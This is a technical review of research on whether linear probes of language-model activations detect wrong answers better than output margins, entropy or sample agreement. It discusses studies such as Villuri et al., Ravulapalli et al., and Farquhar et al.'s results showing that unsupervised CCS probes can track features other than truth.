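If a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together suggest why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

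| Case | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off on the margin |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic test is mostly miscalibration. The concealed part is the 0.076 by which the probe beats the margin.

As a check, they built a task in which the proposed answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is right. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the proposed position scored 0.500, as expected.

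Qwen3-0.6B again output "yes" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the "absent" case. This result is reassuring, because a probe that seemed to detect hidden knowledge on every task would be hard to trust on any of them.

On short mazes, with paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the logic result, but the margin had only 43% of the probe's signal above the chance level of 0.5, compared with 83% on the logic test. So the claim that most of the information is already in the logits does not hold on the task with the fewest surface cues, at least for this very small model.

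### What is left for the probe in larger models

On the logic test, the probe's lead over the margin nearly disappears as the models grow.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
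| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The drop in the 8B model's free replies is explained by 113 replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no", which make up about 60% of its errors. A text search can find these replies, so counting them as disagreements with a probe reveals no new errors.

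The 8B model's margin has an AUROC of 0.980, so the probe's lead of 0.008 removes about two-fifths of the remaining ranking errors. The lead may have shrunk simply because the test became easy. Probe results for the larger models on the mazes would have helped to settle this, but Villuri and colleagues don't give any.

For Qwen3-4B, we can work out from the reported figures how often the probe and the answer were each right. The model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it made 60 errors, 30 on questions the model also got wrong and 30 on questions the model got right.

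| Qwen3-4B (author's calculation, not in the paper) | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1,088 | 30 | 1,118 |
| Answer wrong | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

The two disagree on 82 questions. The answer is wrong on 63% of these and on 2.7% of the rest, a ratio of about 24, so disagreement is a strong warning sign here. But following the probe on all 82 would correct 52 answers and spoil 30, raising accuracy by less than two percentage points.

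The errors overlap heavily. If the probe's errors were independent of the model's, the probe would be wrong on about 4 of the model's 82 errors, but it was wrong on 30. It was right on the other 52, or 63%, but that share is uncertain. Treating every question as independent gives a range of roughly 53% to 73%, and the true range is probably wider because the questions come in groups of 40 that share a proof structure.

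Villuri and colleagues do not report how many of the 52 corrected answers had margins near zero, and they do not compare their results with a check of the model's least confident answers. Checking the 82 answers with the smallest margins might have caught just as many errors.

### When the answer's appearance or the question's difficulty explains the probe

Most probing studies let models write freely, and in that setting Villuri and colleagues could not show that probes add anything. They had models write conclusions and used two other language models to mark them. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than probes did. For the 4B model under strict marking, the text features reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818, and combining them brought no improvement. These models often failed by writing fragments or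 half a conclusion, so wrong answers were usually recognizable from the text.

Crude marking makes the problem worse. A simple keyword match marked 15.7% of the written conclusions as correct, compared with 5.5% under careful marking. Labels from keyword matching depend partly on how an answer looks, so a probe that picks up on appearance will seem to predict correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same problem in ordinary question answering. When labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, the perplexity of Mistral-7B's answers (how improbable the model rates its own text) detected errors with an AUROC of 0.852. The AUROC was only 0.584 when labels came from a language-model judge, which agreed much better with human markers. Simple measures of answer length often detected errors as well as semantic entropy did.

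However, surface text doesn't explain every good result. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. On the four datasets whose prompts contained both a correct and a false answer, a simple comparison of word use scored between 0.69 and 0.98 without using the model. On HaluBench, where that comparison was near chance, two supervised probes still reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, no method clearly beat chance.

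A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. This is a particular risk for probes that read the activations before the model answers. At that point, four simple features of the logic problems, including the number of premises and the depth of the proof, beat every probe that Villuri and colleagues tried.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty fixed. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Across 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and a few facts about the question predicted success about as well as a probe on the activations. But given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so its scores didn't reflect difficulty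 alone. There were only 73 such pairs, and a language model trained to judge the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well.

How much a probe improves on predictions from the question's wording alone seems to vary between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that saw only the question and labels such as its subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the probe was at most 3 percentage points better. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two public trivia datasets, it was 21 to 25 points better. On those same datasets, the probe's advantage for Qwen was more than 3 points but less than half its advantage for Llama. So a null result on one small model may not hold for another, even one of similar size.

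### Probes on another model's activations

If a probe relies on information private to a model, it should do worse on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on activations at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes (*self-probes*) used that model's own activations, and others used another model's activations on the same question.

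On the full test sets, the other model's activations did about as well as the model's own. The one exception was a small lead for Gemma's self-probes on factual questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that a language model trained to predict correctness from the answers of many models was no worse at judging other models than at judging itself.

A likely reason is that the models find the same questions difficult. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can predict one model's errors by recognising questions that the other also gets wrong. Familiar names seem to account for much of this. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets.

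To remove the shared part, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. (This is disagreement between two models' results, not between a probe and an answer.) They report that self-probes now did better on factual questions, by about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In the results that add Qwen3-32B as a fourth source of activations, the gain for the three smaller models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Those numbers imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. On mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even where the models' results differed.

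For factual recall, probes therefore carry some information that the output probabilities lack, but only a little. A probe that mostly tracks how hard a question is can still contradict wrong answers more often than right ones, which is enough for some purposes. That pattern is not evidence that the model has the right answer stored somewhere.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that such probes, when trained on trivia questions, also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions. This held in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the probes predicted success better than the models' own statements of confidence did. Shared difficulty could also explain why the probes worked across datasets, since a question about an obscure person is hard in any dataset.

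### Right answers among the likely tokens

The output probabilities can also contain information about an answer the model didn't give. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for correct answers among the tokens to which a model assigned the highest probabilities. For example, a model might output "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state while giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most likely tokens.

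On questions about well-known subjects from DBpedia (a database drawn from Wikipedia), LLaMA3-8B's written answers were right 9.8% of the time, while its Hits@5 was 48.3% and its Hits@100 was 90.5%. The paper's main text gives 57.9% for Hits@5, but the highest Hits@5 in the detailed results for this model is 48.3%.

The measure is loose because it counts a token as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Washington" would count for "Wellington". Among 100 tokens, some matches are bound to be accidental, and Tao and colleagues do not measure how many.

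They also tested whether the model could use the information in its output probabilities to answer correctly. Their prompt allowed the reply "unsure", so they blocked that reply, took the most likely remaining token and let the model continue from it. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the well-known subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. The largest gain, 11.8 percentage points for LLaMA3-70B, was far smaller than the Hits@k figures might suggest.

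A likely first token is only the start of an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) used a stricter test on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It counted the right first token as readable only if, in the middle layers, that token scored higher than the first tokens of other answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. The right token was readable in 23% to 43% of the cases where the model preferred another token, depending on the model and the reading method. A control probe trained on shuffled labels found it in 10% to 15% of those cases.

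The experimenters then raised the right token's score to the level typical of successful answers. This put it first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer came out right in only 30% to 38%. A user could not reach even that figure, because raising the right token's score requires knowing which token is right.

### Whether a misplaced cut-off explains hidden knowledge

The threshold account fits studies that compare a probe's accuracy with that of the stated answer. For example, it could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result on CREAK, because a model that gives the same answer almost every time will score near 50% on a balanced test, however well its probability margins separate true claims from false ones.

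The choice of cut-off cannot explain the main result of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure K does not depend on one. Training might explain some of their probe's lead over P(True), since the probe was trained on labelled answers and P(True) was not.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, removed that advantage by training on both kinds of information with the same labels. They built a detector from everything outside the activations, including the prompt, the reply, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Adding a probe's score raised the detector's AUROC on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 0.769 to 0.808 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.822 to 0.850 for Qwen2.5-7B.

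On a second task, the models had to recall catalogue codes for software weaknesses and attack methods, and a made-up code counted as an error. Adding the probe raised the AUROC by only 0.004 for Llama and 0.002 for Qwen. The probes alone reached 0.915 and 0.944, but the detectors without them had already reached 0.971 and 0.989. For Qwen, the code it wrote gave an AUROC of 0.983 by itself, which left the probe little room to improve detection.

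These gains are more relevant to practical error detection than a probe's lead over a bare "yes" or "no", and they are modest. The largest model for which Villuri and colleagues compare a probe with the margin has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their logic puzzles and mazes have exact answers that the model must work out from the prompt. Neither task includes common misconceptions, where the model may give a wrong answer high probability and recentring the margin would not help.

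## Disagreement scored as an error detector

Li, Ma and Wang's detector used a probe's score as an additional input but did not check whether the probe contradicted the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored the contradiction itself and compared that score with the model's confidence on the same trials. This is the most direct test so far of whether disagreement marks wrong answers, although the task is artificial.

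### Answers that exist only in the prompt

Each trial lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "baker: paint" and "pilot: sweep". The list is followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and then a question such as "The task for baker is:", to which the model should output "paint". Every trial has new random pairs, so nothing the model learned about bakers in training can help. A probe also can't do well by recognising famous names, as it can on trivia questions.

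An output counts as right if the correct word has the highest logit among 25 possible action words. A random choice among the 25 would be right 4% of the time, and a random choice among the eight words in the prompt 12.5% of the time.

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran 600 trials for each model and divided them into three sets of 200. They fitted a supervised probe at every layer on the first set to predict the correct word, chose the best layer on the second, and refitted the probe on both. They report results only from the third set. They chose the layer on a separate set because a model has dozens of layers, and picking the one with the best test score would inflate that score. They repeated this with three random seeds on 16 open models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and the chosen layer changed from seed to seed in 10 of the 16.

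When the model's output was wrong, the probe picked the right word more often than random guessing among the eight words would. The margin averaged 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6) across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure. In the median model, the probe was right on 29% of the errors.

A probe could beat 12.5% without matching nouns to tasks if, say, it favoured the last word on the list. To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe whose answer didn't depend on the question would be right on one noun in eight. The probe did better than that in 15 of the 16 models, and its average accuracy across all 16 was 37 percentage points higher.

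### The signed score

The score combines the probe's confidence with a sign that shows whether the two signals agree:

c = +(probe's confidence) if the probe and the output give the same word

c = −(probe's confidence) if they give different words

For example, if the right answer is "paint" and the probe gives it a probability of 0.70, c is +0.70 when the model outputs "paint" and −0.70 when it outputs "sweep". The probe's confidence alone is 0.70 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the right output from the wrong one. When the probe is unsure, c is near zero whether or not the probe agrees with the output.

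With 25 candidate words, the score can also flag an error when the probe's choice is wrong. If the model outputs "sweep" and the probe picks "carry", both are wrong and c is still negative. Good detection on this task therefore doesn't imply that the probe could identify the correct word.

### Gains over confidence and entropy

Averaged over the 16 models, the signed score's AUROC for separating right from wrong outputs was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured by its logit gap (interval 0.036 to 0.126), and 0.065 higher than that of agreement among sampled answers (0.016 to 0.117). It was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the output distribution (−0.025 to 0.078), and because this interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no advantage over entropy.

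The probe's raw confidence had an AUROC only 0.003 higher than the model's own (−0.017 to 0.024). So nearly all of the signed score's gain over confidence comes from comparing the probe with the output.

The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Output right | Probe right when output wrong | AUROC gain over confidence | AUROC gain over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 65.3% | +0.209 | +0.205 |
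| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9% | 63.9% | +0.269 | +0.183 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 37.4% | 52.9% | +0.228 | +0.190 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 51.9% | +0.114 | +0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.7% | 33.9% | +0.109 | +0.035 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.0% | 33.7% | +0.062 | −0.007 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 20.4% | 29.5% | +0.127 | +0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 27.6% | +0.086 | +0.014 |
| Pythia-1B | 22.6% | 23.5% | +0.071 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 21.8% | +0.023 | −0.064 |
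| OLMoE-1B-7B | 22.9% | 15.0% | +0.015 | −0.066 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3% | 13.8% | −0.048 | −0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.3% | 8.6% | −0.014 | −0.116 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.9% | 7.7% | −0.053 | −0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.9% | too few errors | +0.025 | +0.084 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | too few errors | +0.046 | +0.048 |

The signed score beat entropy in seven of the eight models where the probe was right on more than a quarter of the model's errors, and lost to entropy in all six models where the probe was right on fewer. This makes sense, because a probe that can't identify the correct answer will contradict right and wrong outputs alike. Anyone planning to use disagreement as a warning can first check, on labelled examples, how often the probe is right when the model is wrong.

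The two most accurate models are the most relevant to present-day use, and both show a gain over entropy. But Qwen2.5-14B made only about four errors in each test set of 200, so its AUROC depends on very few trials. Ravulapalli and colleagues don't test whether a detector that uses both the signed score and entropy does better than one that uses entropy alone. The narrow average lead over entropy is consistent with the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, where the output margin held most of the probe's signal.

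Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code on eight models, using four pairs instead of eight and no random tokens. The signed score's AUROC ranged from 0.813 to 0.951, and the probe was right on 47% to 80% of the model's errors, compared with 25% for guessing among the words in the prompt. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one piece of software. They report no figures for the competing measures in this version, so the comparison with entropy remains unsettled.

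They also tested whether probes keep working when conditions change, by fitting probes for six models, freezing them, and then changing the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. The signed score still beat the model's confidence in all six models under each change, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, it beat confidence in five models, but in OLMoE-1B-7B it fell below confidence by 0.081 in one combination and 0.149 in the other. They didn't compare the frozen probes with entropy, which is harder to beat than confidence.

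The probe mostly stopped working when the prompt did more than list fixed pairs. For Pythia-1.4B, it was right on 30.7% of the model's errors when a later instruction replaced an earlier task, and on 28.4% when a task applied only within a stated part of the prompt. Both figures are close to guessing among the words present. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt didn't help. Instructions that change or apply only in places are common in real documents and code, so these failures limit how far the main result extends.

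### Following the probe

Another experiment shows how often the probe is right when it contradicts the model's output. Whenever the two differed, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the activation away from the word the model had output and towards the word the probe had picked, then ran the remaining layers. They left the activation unchanged when the two agreed. This version of the task had six pairs and 256 distracting tokens.

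Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average, and in Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32.3% to 75.2%. A random change of the same size corrected far fewer errors, so the probe's reading must often have been right.

The push also made between 3% and 36% of right answers wrong, depending on which of the eight models was tested. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reported shares imply that the push corrected a wrong answer in about 21% of all trials and made a right answer wrong in about 12%.

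Qwen2.5-14B was right on 89% of trials before the push, which corrected about 6% of trials and spoiled about 5%. The probe and the output differed on 12% of trials, so roughly 40% or more of those disagreements fell on right answers. Disagreement was still informative, because errors were more common among those trials than the 11% rate across all outputs. But replacing the output with the probe's answer would have gained almost nothing, as with Qwen3-4B on the logic test.

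### Noticing an error and failing because of it

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their probes detect a mistake almost perfectly but do not predict its effect on the final answer.

They wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, with the model's earlier steps already in the conversation. In some versions, they replaced one of these steps with a wrong one. For example, if a shop sells 3 boxes of 4 pens at $2 a pen, an earlier step might give the number of pens as 13 instead of 12. They trained linear probes to separate prompts with a wrong step from prompts without one. They used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

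The best probe for each model detected the wrong step with an AUROC above 0.98, and still reached at least 0.91 on a type of mistake left out of its training, such as a wrong unit or an extra zero. But among the prompts with a wrong step, its score predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53, about chance.

Detecting a wrong step in the prompt is a different task from predicting a wrong final answer. With "13 pens" in the prompt, the model may carry the error forward and answer $26, or it may work from the original question and answer $24. A perfect detector of wrong steps would give both cases a high score, because both contain the wrong step. Goel and colleagues trained the probe only to tell prompts with a wrong step from those without one, which did not reward it for ranking the $26 case above the $24 case. A probe trained on final outcomes might do better, so this probe's failure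 to predict them is only weak evidence that the activations lack that information.

"Failure" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only problems that the model gets wrong with the bad step and right without it. Because the models solved only 13% to 31% of the unaltered problems, most non-failures are problems the model gets wrong either way. The near-chance AUROC shows that the probe can't identify which errors the bad step caused, but it doesn't measure how well the probe separates wrong final answers from right ones.

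Some of the detection may also be easier than it sounds. When Goel and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a probe reached about 0.91 before the first layer, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the altered numbers themselves. At the last token, a probe before the first layer performed at chance, and most of the signal appeared after one layer.

The experiment does show that an alarm about the prompt is a poor basis for deciding what to do. Under one policy, the model redid the suspect step when the probe fired. This lowered the share of prompts that set off the probe from nearly all to 32–39%, without a matching rise in accuracy. Across 65 problems on Qwen2.5-3B, the policy corrected 21 wrong final answers and turned 16 correct ones wrong.

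The probe in the pairing task predicts the answer to the same question the model is answering, so a conflict is directly relevant to that answer. A probe that detects a mistake somewhere in the prompt can be right when the model's answer is also right. Describing both as a model "knowing" something it doesn't say hides this difference.

### Uncertain errors and confident errors

A disagreement flag would be most useful on the model's confident errors, because entropy already catches many of the others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared how entropy and a probe separate these two kinds of error. It used 4,000 questions from PopQA, which asks about people, films and places, and three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

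Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions where the greedy answer was wrong and each sampled answer was either wrong or an abstention. They called an error *uncertain* if at most two of the five samples repeated the greedy answer, and *confident* if at least four did. Their probe read the activation at the end of the question, before the model answered. They trained it to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct.

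The entropy of the first answer token separated uncertain from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model, while the probe's AUROC was 0.59 to 0.71. Adding the probe to entropy changed the AUROC by −0.01 in Llama, +0.02 in Qwen and −0.03 in Gemma, so the probe gave essentially no improvement on this task.

The comparison gives entropy an advantage, though, because entropy and the repetition of sampled answers both come from the output distribution. The probe was tested on a distinction it wasn't trained to make, much as in the arithmetic experiment.

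The probe did help on a different task, picking out errors where the greedy answer was wrong but at least one of the five samples was right. Adding the probe to entropy raised the AUROC by 0.12 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma. In Qwen it lowered the AUROC by 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Each model made only 33 to 71 such errors, so this is only weak evidence that activations carry extra information about which errors are recoverable. The best AUROCs were still too modest for a working detector.

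Neither entropy nor the probe detected confident errors well. Sadeghi and Becker used an entropy cut-off that about one in ten correct answers exceeded. It flagged 63% to 88% of uncertain errors, depending on the model, but only 22% to 41% of confident ones. With a similar cut-off, this form of the probe also flagged confident errors less often than uncertain ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points.

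### When the grouping and the score share a source

The overlap between repeated sampling and entropy is one case of a more general problem. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this problem can distort a result. They sampled three answers to each question from each of four models and kept the questions where all three were wrong. They separated errors where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer from errors where its answers varied.

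Disagreement among the three samples distinguished the varied errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for the repeated errors. Much of this gap follows from how the two kinds of error were defined. If a model answers "baseball" three times, its samples can't disagree, and most correct answers repeat in the same way. The measure used to form the groups and the measure used to score them had a correlation of −0.94 or stronger.

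Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups and scored them with measures that don't reuse the grouping calculation. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 when they measured differences in the wording of the full replies, and to 0.08–0.26 when they measured differences in meaning. It remained above zero in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so repeated errors are harder to detect, though by much less than the raw comparison suggests. For one model, they also used separate samples for grouping and scoring. The gap remained on two datasets and nearly vanished on the third.

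The share of errors that were repeated depended on the model and on what counted as the same answer. When answers were matched by shared words, repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of errors. A stricter test, which required each answer to imply the other, reduced the share in every setting, in one case from 65% to 20%.

Signals from inside the generation process can help detect some of these errors. Two of the four models were diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer gradually instead of writing it token by token. A detector that used only the timing and confidence of tokens within a single answer, without comparing samples, separated repeated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. This is some evidence that the generation process differs between confident errors and correct answers, although the detector was better at identifying varied errors.

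### Agreement between perturbed reasoning paths

Researchers can also create disagreement by disturbing a model's activations and checking whether its answer changes. In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) generated five reasoning paths per question, adding random noise to the model's activations at the start of each. The method uses no probe and needs no labelled examples. The table gives the share of wrong answers by how many of the five paths reached the same answer, for GSM8K's school mathematics problems and MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions.

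| Model | GSM8K, 5 agree | GSM8K, 4 agree | GSM8K, 3 agree | MMLU, 5 agree | MMLU, 4 agree | MMLU, 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 22.3% | 37.7% | 12.7% | 35.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 14.4% | 24.1% | 50.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.0% | 18.9% | 33.3% | 22.5% | 41.1% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 4.9% | 15.6% | 28.2% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.8% | 16.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% | 43.4% | 59.8% |

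On mathematics, agreement is a good guide to correctness for every model. Jerge and Evans summarise the error rate under unanimous agreement as below 15%, but three of the five models exceed that on MMLU. Agreement gave almost no information for gpt-oss-20B on MMLU, where 262 of its 430 unanimous answers were wrong. That model produced unusable text under the standard method, so Jerge and Evans fed back activations from its first layer instead of its last. Its MMLU accuracy was only 36.8% even without noise, so the set-up may be at fault.

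Flagging every answer that was not unanimous would have caught 78% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on MMLU. But about half of all answers would have been flagged, and slightly more than half of those were right. Noise may not be essential. On GSM8K, a majority vote over five paths raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 5.4 points without noise and by 7.2 points with it.

Larger commercial models make confident errors too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested the consistency of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 with checks that included rewording the question, negating it and changing the order of the options. The odds of an error were about 8.2 times as high for answers with low consistency, yet between 4.6% and 8.2% of all cases were consistent and wrong. In most of these errors the model returned the same wrong answer each time, so rewording a question is not a reliable way to expose them.

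Agreement among a model's samples can be a much weaker sign of correctness on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier results in which gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement is due to an option's position rather than its content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed which answers models preferred. But for 28% of the GPQA questions in its audit, gpt-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer in every experimenter's runs, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain all of these errors.

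### Combining more than two signals

All these experiments compare two signals at a time, or several readings of the same kind. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) combined many more by training classifiers on P(True), stated confidence, token probabilities and several measures of agreement between samples. With enough labelled answers, the best classifier beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were often small, for example from 0.86 to 0.88 in AUROC for GPT-4o on programming problems. Classifiers that used only agreement between sampled texts did nearly as well as those that used every signal. None of the inputs came from activations, so the study doesn't show what a probe would add.

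An AUROC for the combined score also doesn't show which conflicts between signals predict wrong answers. To show that, a study would have to group questions by which signals agree (for example, the stated answer, P(True) and a probe) and report the error rate in each group. A search found no study that does this with three or more truth signals on the same questions.

A simple calculation shows what such a table could add. Suppose three signals, one of them the model's stated answer, each answer yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and make independent errors. All three would agree on 52% of questions, and the stated answer would be wrong on only 1.5% of those. If one of the other signals agreed with the stated answer and one disagreed, the stated answer would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as its overall error rate, so the single disagreement would not indicate a higher risk of error.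 If both disagreed, it would be wrong 80% of the time. Real signals from one model share many of their errors, which would make unanimous agreement less reassuring than in this example, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

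## Supervised and unsupervised probes compared

Two probes that read the same activations are likely to share errors, but a supervised probe and an unsupervised one can still disagree because their fitting methods have different objectives. Supervised fitting matches the probe's outputs to the labels. CCS searches for a feature that flips between the two halves of a contrast pair, and PCA finds the direction along which the halves differ most.

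On plain factual questions, supervised fitting, CCS and PCA may all pick out truth. But suppose each question comes with a professor's opinion that is right half the time. The opinion doesn't predict the labels, so using it doesn't improve the supervised fit. However, exactly one statement in each contrast pair matches the professor's opinion, just as exactly one is true. CCS can therefore settle on either feature, while PCA settles on the one with the larger effect on the activations, which researchers call the more *salient* feature. If an unsupervised probe tracks agreement with the professor, it will contradict a good supervised probe mainly on questions the professor gets wrong, where the supervised probe will be right.

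### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot tell truth from other features. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the later work on semantic entropy.) Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its verdict on every question is h(q). The proof only requires putting the probe into the two loss terms and the final score:

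L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = [min{h, 1 − h}]² = 0

score for "yes" = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

For example, let h be 1 if the question names a person and 0 otherwise. For "Is Sting a police officer?", the probe gives 1 to the "yes" half and 0 to the "no" half. For "Is Paris in Australia?", it gives 0 and 1. Both pairs are perfectly consistent and confident, yet the probe answers "yes" to every question that names a person.

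A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, as real ones do. Any such probe can be made to give any chosen set of verdicts, with no change in loss, by replacing both of its outputs p with 1 − p wherever its verdict differs from the chosen one. In the earlier Sting example, the outputs were 0.1 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", for a score of 0.15. Flipping them gives 0.9 and 0.2, for a score of 0.85, and changes the verdict from "no" to "yes". The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

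The original confidence term changes from 0.01 to 0.04 because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version, which takes the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). This version stays at 0.01 after the flip.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Whether a question names a person is the same for both halves of its contrast pair, so a probe that read only this feature would give both halves the same output and have a high loss. To get a low loss, it would have to read a combination of the feature and the last word, which a linear probe can do only if that combination has its own direction in the activations. The loss is therefore no reason to expect CCS to find truth, and experiments are needed to determine which feature it finds.

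### Unsupervised probes that follow the wrong feature

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to prompts. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and one of their tasks was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They compared CCS and PCA with k-means, which sorts the contrast-pair differences into two clusters.

With an ordinary prompt, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews accurately. The experimenters then ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS for many random seeds.

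A more realistic version added a character's opinion, again at random, as either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, a single mention of the opinion did not produce this pattern, but several repetitions produced a similar one. The probes may be detecting whether the answer at the end of the prompt repeats the word in Alice's opinion, rather than representing what she believes, because that would produce the same results.

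Supervised logistic regression worked well in all of these experiments. So when it disagreed with the unsupervised probes in the Alice experiment, it was right, and the agreement among CCS, PCA and k-means was not evidence that they were correct. However, Farquhar and colleagues report logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising labels.

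CCS and PCA also disagreed in one experiment. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and worked examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. PCA and k-means still classified companies correctly, while almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reports that CCS never picked up Alice's opinion in a similar test on Mistral-7B, and suggests this is because the smaller model represents the opinion less clearly than the correct choice. Which method is more accurate when the two disagree can therefore depend on the model.

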